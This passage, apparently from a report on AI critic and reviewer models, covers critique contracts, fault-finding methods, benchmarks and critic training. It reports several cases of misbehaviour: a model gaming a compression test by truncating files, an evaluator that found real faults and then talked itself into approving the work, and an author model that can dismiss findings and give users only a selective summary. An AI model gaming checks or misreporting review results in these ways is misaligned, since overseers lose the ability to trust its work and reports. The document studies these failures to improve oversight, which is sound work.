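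GitHub considers a review most valuable after the author has planned a substantial change but before it has written any code. In the formula, *S* is large at that point because a fault in the plan could spoil everything built on it.

These terms cover most of what a contract needs, but they leave several decisions to the author model. It normally chooses when to consult the critic, so work that it wrongly considers simple may get no review unless the user asks for one. It can also reject a blocking issue. And it gives the user its own summary of the critique instead of the full text, so the user might never find out if it dismissed a serious finding for a bad reason.

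### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described a more demanding contract for the critic in *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*. Claude tended to praise its own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, so Rajasekaran split the job between a *generator* (the author model) and an *evaluator* (the critic).

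The first version designed web pages, and the evaluator judged them by four criteria:

- design quality, meaning whether the page feels like a coherent whole with its own identity;
- originality, meaning whether it shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and defaults;
- craft, meaning competent typography, spacing and contrast;
- functionality, meaning whether people can find what they need and complete their tasks.

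Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the page and wrote a critique for the generator. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds. Later pages were generally better, although Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from a middle round.

Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and even the first pages were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The evaluator hadn't written anything yet, so some of the improvement came from telling the author what good work was.

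For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, the *planner*, which turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification. The generator then built one feature at a time in stages called *sprints*. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on a *sprint contract*, and the generator wrote code only after that.

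Agreeing on the tests first makes it harder for the author to redefine the goal afterwards to match what it built. But it also lets the author influence the tests used to judge its work. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 here, so they may well have overlooked the same requirements.

At the end of a sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each against a hard threshold. If any grade fell short, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback. Averaging the grades could hide a serious problem, since scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 average 7.5, which looks like a pass.

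Rajasekaran tested the system by asking it to build a program for making retro video games. The specification had 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria for the level editor. Narrow criteria like these produced findings that the generator could act on directly. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* gives the example of a criterion that a user can fill a rectangle by dragging the mouse. The evaluator marked this criterion as failed because the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. It also identified the function that should have filled in the rest but never ran.

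*Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, from Understanding Data, reports that a single agent with the same request took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. Rajasekaran could play the full system's game, though the character sank into a platform and then reached a wall too high to jump.

The evaluator was not this strict in early runs. It found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. A hard threshold does little good if the critic can dismiss the finding that should trigger it. The evaluator also tended to test superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote the prompt to correct them. It took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in features it had barely tried.

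With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator had built it. The next request, for a browser-based music production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record. It could not judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

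But the generator now often handled tasks well alone that had needed an evaluator with Opus 4.5, and for those the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the author model does reliably by itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* later advised developers to remove separate verification steps left over from older models, because Opus 5 already checks its own work.

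This is one engineer's account of a few runs, not a controlled trial. Besides the critic, the full system had a planner, a longer specification, more time and more money, so we can't credit the better game to the critic alone. The person who built the system also judged the results. Rajasekaran later removed components one at a time, which is a better test, but reported impressions of the effects instead of measurements.

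### Strict and neutral wording

The wording of a contract can affect the work as well as the review. Rajasekaran's design criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", which pushed the generator's pages towards a particular look.

For a critic, the more common worry is that cautious instructions will lead it to leave out real faults. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that this model may follow instructions such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" more faithfully than earlier models did. It may examine the code just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it judges to be below the stated bar. A developer who sees fewer reported bugs might wrongly conclude that the new model is worse at finding them.

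Anthropic suggests asking the critic for every finding, each with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the findings in a separate step. The developer can then change the threshold without running the review again. If the critic has to filter its findings in the same step, Anthropic recommends giving it a concrete threshold, such as reporting anything that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result. Anthropic gives no figures to support this advice.

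Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the opposite change, harsher wording. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored explanations by four models, including itself, on nine criteria. The ordinary prompt already told it to be very critical without inventing faults. The harsh version added three reminders to act as a harsh critic, two of which also told it to be fair. Average scores fell for every model on eight of the nine criteria, and scores became more spread out.

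Coherence scores changed the most. Under the ordinary prompt, all four models scored between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5. Under the harsh one, three scored between 4.31 and 4.50, while GPT-OSS gave its own explanations 3.63. Overton had no independent check on which explanations were incoherent, so the harsh scores may be more accurate or just lower.

To tell those two apart, a developer needs examples whose faults they already know. Srikanth recommends trying a new rule on one change that should trigger it, one similar but acceptable change, and one unrelated change. If a stricter prompt makes the critic complain about all three, the critic has become harsher but no better at finding faults.

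## How a critic finds faults

A contract settles what a critic sees and what it must return, but it usually leaves open how the critic looks for faults. The critic can read the work for inconsistencies, solve the task itself and compare answers, check the steps one at a time, run the work, or look up its sources. A short program shows what several of these methods catch and miss. Suppose the task was to return the length of the longest run of one repeated character in a string, with a single example: `"aabbbc"` should give 3. The author model wrote:

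```python
def longest_run(s):
    best, run = 0, 1
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] == s[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

The variable `run` counts the characters in the current run. Whenever the character changes, the function stores the count in `best` if it is the largest so far, then starts counting again. The example correctly gives 3. But the function never stores the count for the run that ends the string, so `"abbb"` gives 1 instead of 3.

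### Reading for inconsistency

The easiest method is to read the work and look for parts that conflict with each other or with the task. This is enough to catch the false inference in the Harbour Road note, because the note contains both the conclusion and the figures that refute it. It works less well on the program, where each line is sensible and consistent with the others. To find the bug, the reader has to think of a string that ends in its longest run.

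A critic that only reads the work also misses errors that are consistent throughout. If all the note's figures came from the wrong road, its arithmetic and conclusion could still agree.

### Solving the task afresh

A critic can instead do the task itself and compare its answer with the author's. This catches a wrong answer whatever mistake produced it, and the critic doesn't have to follow the author's method. But this takes about as much work as the original task, and it's only possible if the critic can do the task.

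A disagreement between two programs also doesn't show which one is right. Suppose the critic writes its own version of `longest_run`, identical except that the last line is `return max(best, run)`. The two versions disagree on `"abbb"`, where the critic's is right, and on the empty string, where the original correctly returns 0 and the critic's returns 1. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs in general.

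A critic may be right when it rejects a program that is supposed to be correct. Farrag looked at 82 cases in which a model had rejected such a program and proposed a repair that gave a different output from the original on some input. The task permitted that input in 64 cases. The written requirement supported the repair in 57 of those and the original program in only 2. Typical inputs were negative numbers, or integers too large for the computer to store exactly as decimals.

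### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Comparing answers can't expose bad reasoning that happens to end in the right place. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured how much this matters. They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions, and damaged them in four ways that kept the original final answer:

- they removed a fact from the problem that the solution needed;
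- they shuffled the steps of the solution;
- they deleted an essential step;
- they had a model rewrite the solution as a circular argument, which asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

After checking the results by hand, the researchers had 1,001 flawed solutions with the expected final answer. For comparison, they prepared 861 sound solutions and 861 flawed ones with wrong answers. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The researchers counted a flaw as caught if the solution scored below 3.

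Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. When a flawed solution had the expected answer, Claude Fable 5 gave it full marks 16.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.1%, GPT-5 48.4% and the older o1 74.8%. All nine gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, so they weren't simply grading generously or harshly.

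The researchers gave similar tasks to 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the expected answer. People were much worse than the models at solving problems but better than most of them at catching these flaws. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also had harder ones and did worse on them.

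Models' performance also depended on the type of flaw. They mostly noticed circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did badly on missing ones. Some teachers wouldn't penalise a missing step if the reader could easily supply it. The grading instructions mentioned logical leaps, but none of their six examples showed a missing step, and people were also close to chance on these solutions. So models may have done worse on missing steps partly because of disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out. This explanation is weaker for shuffled steps, because one of the examples showed a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 out of 3.

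A critic may check a solution's answer and overlook a flawed step. The researchers read 100 examples of the reasoning that models produced while grading solutions. In 38, the model solved the problem itself before judging the solution, and in the other 62 it followed the solution's steps. In 23 of the 100, the model missed the flaw, and in 12 it noticed something odd but found a reason to excuse it. The researchers classified the model's approach separately from how it handled the flaw, so some of the models that missed a flaw had been following the steps.

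In one published case, GPT-5.4 first confirmed that the final answer was correct, then recalculated each quantity and treated the solution's scrambled order as a matter of presentation. In another, the problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike ride. The first stop was after 20 miles and the second was 15 miles before the end. The solution calculated that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 followed the steps and noticed the gap, but assumed that the student had done the subtraction without writing it down.

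Sun and colleagues also tested whether the verdict depended on the final answer. They took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. Rejecting the altered solution is correct, because its answer is now wrong. The reversals show that the verdict depended heavily on the answer, but a model that reversed its verdict may still have missed the flawed step.

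### Checking each step

A critic can look for faults by checking every step. In mathematics, this means checking whether each line follows from the lines before it. In a program, the critic can choose an input and work out by hand what each line does with it. In an example from Farrag, Claude Haiku reviewed a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never finish.

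Tracing works only if the critic picks an input that exposes the bug. With `"aabbbc"`, `longest_run` stores the 3 when it reaches the final `c`, so the bug doesn't show. With `"abbb"`, the loop ends while `run` is 3 and `best` is still 1.

*Process reward models*, which are trained specifically to score the steps of a mathematical solution, also miss flaws when the answer is right. Sun and colleagues found that one of them caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with the expected answer. It caught 91% of circular arguments and 49% of missing steps. The researchers suggest that such models take too little account of what came before. In the bike problem, "he travelled 25 miles between the stops" is true, so a critic that checks only whether the statement is true will accept it. The critic also has to check whether the steps so far establish it.

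### Running the work

Running code can help a critic a great deal, because the critic can then observe what a program does instead of predicting it. Deng and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to find inputs that would break faulty programs. It succeeded for 16.1% of the programs when it could only read them, and for 40.6% when it could also run its own code.

The benefit depends on what the critic runs. Farrag gave six models the results of running the examples in each task description. With these results, the models rejected sound programs only 1.5 percentage points less often and accepted faulty ones 0.5 points less often. Authors usually make sure that their programs handle the examples they can see, as `longest_run` handles its only example, so passing them is weak evidence that a program is sound.

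Passing a longer list of tests isn't conclusive either. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a program that had to produce a compressed file. The official test checked only that the file was smaller than another one. The model wrote the program to cut off the end of the file until it was small enough. The program passed the test, but the file no longer worked as a compressed file. A critic that tried to open it would have found the problem immediately.

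A run also gives no information about features the critic doesn't try, which is how Anthropic's browser-using evaluator missed some bugs. Many kinds of work, such as the Harbour Road note, can't be run.

### Looking up sources

The nearest equivalent to running a factual report is comparing it with its sources. The critic takes each claim, finds the passage that should support it, and checks whether it does. This catches invented figures and misquotations. To catch omissions, such as the missing hospital in the Harbour Road note, the critic must also list the source's facts and look for each one in the report, as with the medical notes.

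Looking up sources can only show that the work agrees with them. If the city's report has the wrong number of cycle trips, a note that copies the number will pass. Sinha and colleagues give a related reason for testing critics on programs instead of public claims. People often disagree about what would establish the truth in social and political questions, whereas a program either gives the right output for an input or doesn't, provided the task is clear.

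### Critiques that carry their own proof

A critique can point to the right place without finding the fault. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight agents reviewed code changes that each contained a known security fault. A judge credited them with finding it in 63.3% of reviews. The agents also reviewed versions with the fault fixed, and in 74.9% of those reviews they still reported a problem in a file where the fault had been. Some of these reports may have described other real problems, but a reader who gave credit just for naming the right file would have counted all of them as finding the original fault.

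A finding is much harder to fake if it comes with a witness, such as an input that makes the program fail. For `longest_run`, the critic can write:

```python
assert longest_run("abbb") == 3
```

Python stops with an error if the statement after `assert` is false, so anyone can run this line and see it fail without trusting the critic or understanding the loop. The test is a valid witness because the task permits the input `"abbb"`, the correct output is 3, and the function returns something else. If any of these were untrue, the test would not show a fault in the function. For example, a critic that wrote `== 4` would also get a failure, but the mistake would be in the test.

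The same method can check a repair. Changing the last line to `return max(best, run)` makes the test pass, but `longest_run("")`, which used to return 0 correctly, now returns 1. A correct version ends with `return max(best, run) if s else 0`, which handles the empty string separately.

The hard part of finding a fault is often knowing the correct output. *ExecCritic* (2026) tells a test-writing model to work out the expected behaviour only from the reported problem, the documentation, and the existing code and tests. The model's tests may require an exact value or message only if one of these sources specifies it. Without this rule, a test could reject a sound program for wording an error message differently.

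Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 programs and code changes that had already passed their benchmarks' official tests. One agent divided each task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the work might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. The work had to fail the test and, as an additional safeguard, the benchmark's reference solution had to pass it. A second agent then discarded any test that demanded something the task description didn't.

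The second agent is necessary because a reference solution contains many arbitrary choices. In an earlier study that Yao and colleagues cite, reviewers could confirm as wrong only 28.6% of the solutions that behaved differently from the reference. Using both checks, Yao and colleagues refuted 34.4% of the solutions that had passed. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which has tests written specially for the purpose. The second agent was also a model, so these figures depend on how it interpreted each task's requirements.

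Crashes are easier to judge, because the critic doesn't need to know the correct output. In Sheng, Kezic and colleagues' *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), models try to crash real open-source software, and a crash counts only if it happens the same way three times. Looking for crashes wouldn't help with `longest_run`, which returns its wrong answer without crashing. In mathematics, a counterexample written in ordinary language can be as hard to verify as the claim it is meant to refute. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) has models write counterexamples in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

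An input that makes a program fail proves that the program is wrong, but not that the critic has understood why. Deng and colleagues trained a critic, Arbiter, to supply such an input with each rejection, and had three competitive programmers check 400 of its explanations. The input worked for 71.6% of the correct explanations and for 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. Requiring a working input would therefore remove most of the bad explanations, but also more than a quarter of the good ones.

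### How well models produce counterexamples

Scores on newer benchmarks are far higher than the 9% of early 2025, but they aren't directly comparable because the newer benchmarks use different programs from Sinha and colleagues'.

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 faulty model-written programs that each passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They asked 12 models for an input on which each program fails, together with the correct output. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time on average when told that the program was faulty, and 49.9% when they first had to decide whether it was. They rarely failed by producing an input that the task doesn't permit, since 86.4% of the inputs were valid. More often, they failed to think of an input that would expose the fault.

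*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs from a Chinese programming site where members try to break each other's solutions. The programs in its harder set had passed all the site's standard tests before another member found an input that broke them. Every model tested broke fewer than half of these programs in a single attempt. Deng and colleagues later tested newer models on the same set, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. They also built a new set from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad.

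| What the model had to do | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expose a fault it knows is there (Bansal and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.8% |
| Notice the fault, then expose it (Bansal and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% |
| Break programs that had passed a site's standard tests (Deng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Break faulty programs for the harder 2026 Olympiad problems (Deng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.6% |
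| Crash real software (Sheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 of 77 cases |

Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best current critics can do. Still, in 13 of the 77 software cases, none of the three models that Sheng and colleagues tested caused a crash, even though each case contained a confirmed fault.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most code review involves larger programs than these, and the reviewer doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. OpenAI's reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, checks *pull requests*, the changes that a programmer or coding agent submits for approval.

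GPT-5 caught more critical bugs with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. When it saw only the changed lines, it still made many useful comments. But a change can be correct in itself and still break something elsewhere that depends on it, and a reviewer that sees only the changed lines has to guess whether this will happen. The experiment gave GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to run code at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Further training for code review improved the results again, and the model with this training, GPT-5-Codex, was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

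The human judges in this comparison were experienced engineers, but they were reviewing other people's code. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said the judges struggled to tell whether a comment was correct. Trębacz had the same difficulty with familiar code, and several times thought a comment was wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right.

OpenAI therefore also looked at what programmers did with the comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. The 36% is not an error rate for Codex, because some comments were false alarms and some of the remaining pull requests presumably contained faults the reviewer missed. The 46% and 53% don't measure precision either, because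 an author may ignore a correct comment about a small problem or accept a mistaken one to get the change approved. The reviewer might be less accurate on Codex's code, but the gap could also reflect differences in the kinds of work people give to Codex.

The researchers then varied how much computation the reviewer could use. They took faults that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and measured how many the newer GPT-5.1-Codex also found. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults. Extra computation mainly helped it judge how confident to be and avoid false alarms. It consistently found a larger share of the faults in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its share on Codex's code fell faster as computation was reduced.

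Trębacz and colleagues caution that the test can't show whether a new fault that the reviewer finds with extra time is real, because it contains only faults that people had already identified. The test is also biased in the reviewer's favour. A model of the same kind first reported these faults, so the test probably contains few that such models tend to overlook.

### Whether checking is cheaper than producing

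OpenAI's results suggest that checking an answer can take much less effort than producing one, but several other studies suggest otherwise. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the 12 models solved 63.1% of the problems on average and exposed 61.3% of the faults, so neither task was clearly easier. Individual models differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems but exposed only 68.8% of the faults, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% and exposed 79.8%. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning when grading a flawed solution, with the expected answer provided, than when solving the problem themselves, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

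Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of faults. OpenAI's test used faults that a reviewer had already found in changes to large programs, where writing the code can take a long search. The contest programs are short, and many of their faults had survived extensive testing. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate on their programs above 90%, but only by letting models try repeatedly, up to 20,000 times per program in some experiments.

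Once a critic has found a witness, confirming it costs almost nothing. A full audit by Yao and colleagues' method cost roughly $9 per solution, judging by their figures, while running an existing test on another solution to the same task takes only one more execution. They saved money by auditing a few solutions to each task in full and running the resulting tests on all the others. This cost 84.6% less than auditing every solution in full and caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audits had refuted. However, the full audits supported only about half of the cheaper method's refutations. When a test required something that the task description had left unclear, the cheaper method applied that requirement to every solution.

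None of these studies measures how much effort it takes to show that work has no faults, which is a different task from finding one. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that had full marks and no known faults, favouring problems where members had often broken solutions before. After many attempts, a model broke more than 10% of them. The remaining programs may be correct, or they may fail on an input that nobody has tried.

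## How critics are trained

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. Training a model specifically to critique requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. This is hard because people most need a critic when they can't easily judge the work themselves. The first large attempt avoided this problem by having people insert faults into the work themselves.

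### CriticGPT and planted errors

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It was a GPT-4-family model that McAleese and colleagues trained with RLHF on critiques instead of answers. In an added first step, contractors inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

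The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained an invented problem or a nitpick, and how good it was overall. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model trained to predict the overall rankings.

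Planting errors made the rankings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary faulty code was better. A critique might make an obscure claim that the contractor couldn't check, or miss the worst bug without the contractor noticing. Some ordinary answers also have no serious bug to find. With a planted bug, contractors could first check whether each critique found it. They agreed more on that question than on any other, and knowing about the bug also made them agree more about which critique was better overall.

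A reward model can learn little from rankings that contradict each other. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is why critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in their automated tests.

However, planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make by themselves. They were more severe, on average, than the natural bugs labelers had already caught, and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

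### Searching for a longer critique

A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. After training, the model was cautious. Its comments were more often right than ChatGPT's, but it could leave out more of the real problems. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a procedure called *force sampling beam search*, which makes the model write more comments and keeps the best results:

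1. The software writes the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to choose a passage and comment on it. The model does this four times, producing four short critiques.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software adds another opening mark to each of the two, and the model continues each one in four ways. This gives eight longer critiques.
4. The software repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds.

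The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, so there are 28 candidates. In general, with *n* continuations at a time, *k* critiques kept and *d* rounds, the number is

*n* × [*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The software then picks the candidate, from any round, with the highest value of

reward-model score + *L* × number of quoted passages.

The number *L* is the bonus a critique receives for each passage it quotes. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique that quotes two passages and 0.4 to one that quotes five. The longer critique wins if 0.4 + 5*L* > 1.0 + 2*L*, or *L* > 0.2. Raising *L* therefore favours recall but allows more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced averages of between two and five quoted passages, and most of their results use the setting that averaged four. Developers can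 change *L* without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

### How well CriticGPT worked

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The 63% is a better guide to practical use, since most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs. CriticGPT invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, so neither figure means that its findings were more accurate.

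The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second labeler rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

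This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT objected to half of the answers, for example, it would have led reviewers to a serious problem in 12% of all the answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted objections they would not have thought of, or agreed with, on their own.

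When contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims, though still more than critiques written by people working alone.

CriticGPT had serious limits. The code was usually short, and the critic could not look through a larger program. It still raised many false alarms and exaggerated small points. In the "/safedir" example, it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing to them.

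The critic didn't help much with hard problems. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. An early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues think this may be because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic got only one attempt to find the flaw in a wrong one. They did not test whether labelers who use a critic train a better model, because the experiment would have cost too much.

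### Rewarding a critic for what the author does next

Collecting the rankings for CriticGPT took contractors several months. A method that needs less human work is to give the critique to the author model, let it revise its work, and reward the critic if the revision is correct. If tests or an answer key can check the revision, nobody has to read the critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this method, called CTRL, to programs and checked each revised program by running it.

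Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed that this reward has a weakness. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as both author and critic on school mathematics problems, and trained only the critic. They tried three rewards, which depend on whether the author's answer was right before and after the critique:

| Author's answer | Final answer only | Change in correctness | Extra credit for repairs |
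|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It rarely led the author to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it didn't get much better at prompting corrections to wrong answers. With the third, it became too aggressive. It prompted more corrections to wrong answers but still led the author to abandon right ones. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

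Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because all three rewards depend on the author's answers and none depends directly on the critic's verdict. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how that could distort the verdict. Suppose the critic estimates that an answer has probability *q* of being wrong. If the critic objects, the author will repair 30% of wrong answers and abandon 50% of right ones. If the critic approves, the author changes nothing. Under the first reward, objecting gains 0.3*q* on average and loses 0.5(1 − *q*), so it increases the expected reward only if *q* is above 62.5%. To maximize its reward, the critic would therefore approve an answer that is 60% likely to be wrong. Under the third reward, losing a right answer subtracts only 0.2, so objecting increases the expected reward whenever *q* is above 25%. The critic would then object to an answer that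 is 70% likely to be right.

The second reward creates the same incentive as the first because it equals the first minus a number fixed before the critic wrote anything.

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and the model that wrote the answer doesn't revise it. In the second, the main reward is for a correct revision, but the critic still earns 0.2 for a correct verdict. This smaller reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model help the critic keep its ability to judge answers.

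On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model writing the answers got 36.9% right by itself. With a critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques, it got 44.2% right, and the critic's verdicts were 66.5% accurate. Training the critic with CTRL raised these figures to 46.1% and 69.3%, and training it with Critique-RL raised them to 48.6% and 82.8%.

Rewarding correct verdicts may matter more than dividing the training into stages. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage but kept the reward for correct verdicts in the second, the critic's verdicts were still 79.7% accurate and the author's final score was only one point lower. Critics that judge answers better also seem to give better advice. In another test, an answer key identified the wrong answers, so the critics only had to suggest improvements, and the Critique-RL critic still helped the author most.

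However, the answer key covers only the final answer, so a critic gets full credit for approving bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. This could reinforce the tendency that Sun and colleagues found in models that grade solutions. The method as described also needs an answer key or an equivalent, which essays don't have.

### Training the critic and the author together

For writing, a model has to judge whether a revision is better, and an improved revision is weak evidence that the critique helped, because a model can improve a draft without one. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, whose drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks. Revising without a critique raised the score by 0.97. A generic critique raised it by 1.01, and a critique written for a different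 draft raised it by 0.55. When a critic they had trained critiqued the right draft, the score rose by 2.78, and roughly a third of that gain would have come from revising without a critique.

A critique's usefulness also depends on the author, because a small model can't always carry out good advice. When Kim and colleagues replaced a critic with a larger model, a judge rated the critiques higher, but the author's revisions hardly improved on average. When they kept the critiques and replaced the author with a larger model, the new author followed the advice more closely and improved more.

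The critic receives its reward only after the author has responded. A judge model reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which serves as the reward. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, the author revises the draft once for each, and training makes the critiques with above-average scores more likely.

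The author is trained next. Another judge, which isn't shown the critique, picks out revisions that are better than the original drafts, and the author learns to prefer the revision in each pair. This teaches it to write first drafts that are more like its revisions. But its weaknesses then change, so old advice may no longer help. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between training the critic and training the author, for three rounds.

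After this training, the author model's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72. Most of the gain didn't depend on the new reward, since an author trained on revisions that followed the advice of an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters reached 75.41. Replacing that critic with an 8-billion-parameter one trained on TAIScore raised the score to 75.96, and alternating the training, with the same total amount of data, added the remaining 0.76 points.

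Human readers saw bigger differences than these scores suggest. Three students compared outputs on 50 writing tasks without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the output of the author model trained with the small specialised critic on 35 tasks, and that of the one trained with the large critic on 7. They preferred the output from alternating training on 36 tasks, and from single-stage training on 5. This is reasonable evidence for the method, but the test was small and covered only one kind of task.

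The reward favours critiques that the author can act on. A critic trained this way may learn to omit serious faults that the author can't repair, even though a human reader would want to know about them. The critic may also suit one author better than another. Critics trained for two smaller authors helped Qwen3-8B less than the critic trained for Qwen3-8B.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also trains critics alongside the models they advise, which are agents that act in open-ended environments. The critic sees the official score for each attempt and may make only one or two suggestions. It has to explain a known result, which is easier than judging whether the attempt succeeded.

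### Human critiques as a reference

Developers can reward a critique for its content rather than for what it leads to. This is most clearly needed when a model compares two answers and chooses the better one, because training usually rewards only the choice, and a model that guesses will be right half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that models comparing two answers often chose the right one for a bad reason. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution, called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those made by a small model trained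 specially for such comparisons. Rewarding models for correct choices would reinforce these flawed critiques.

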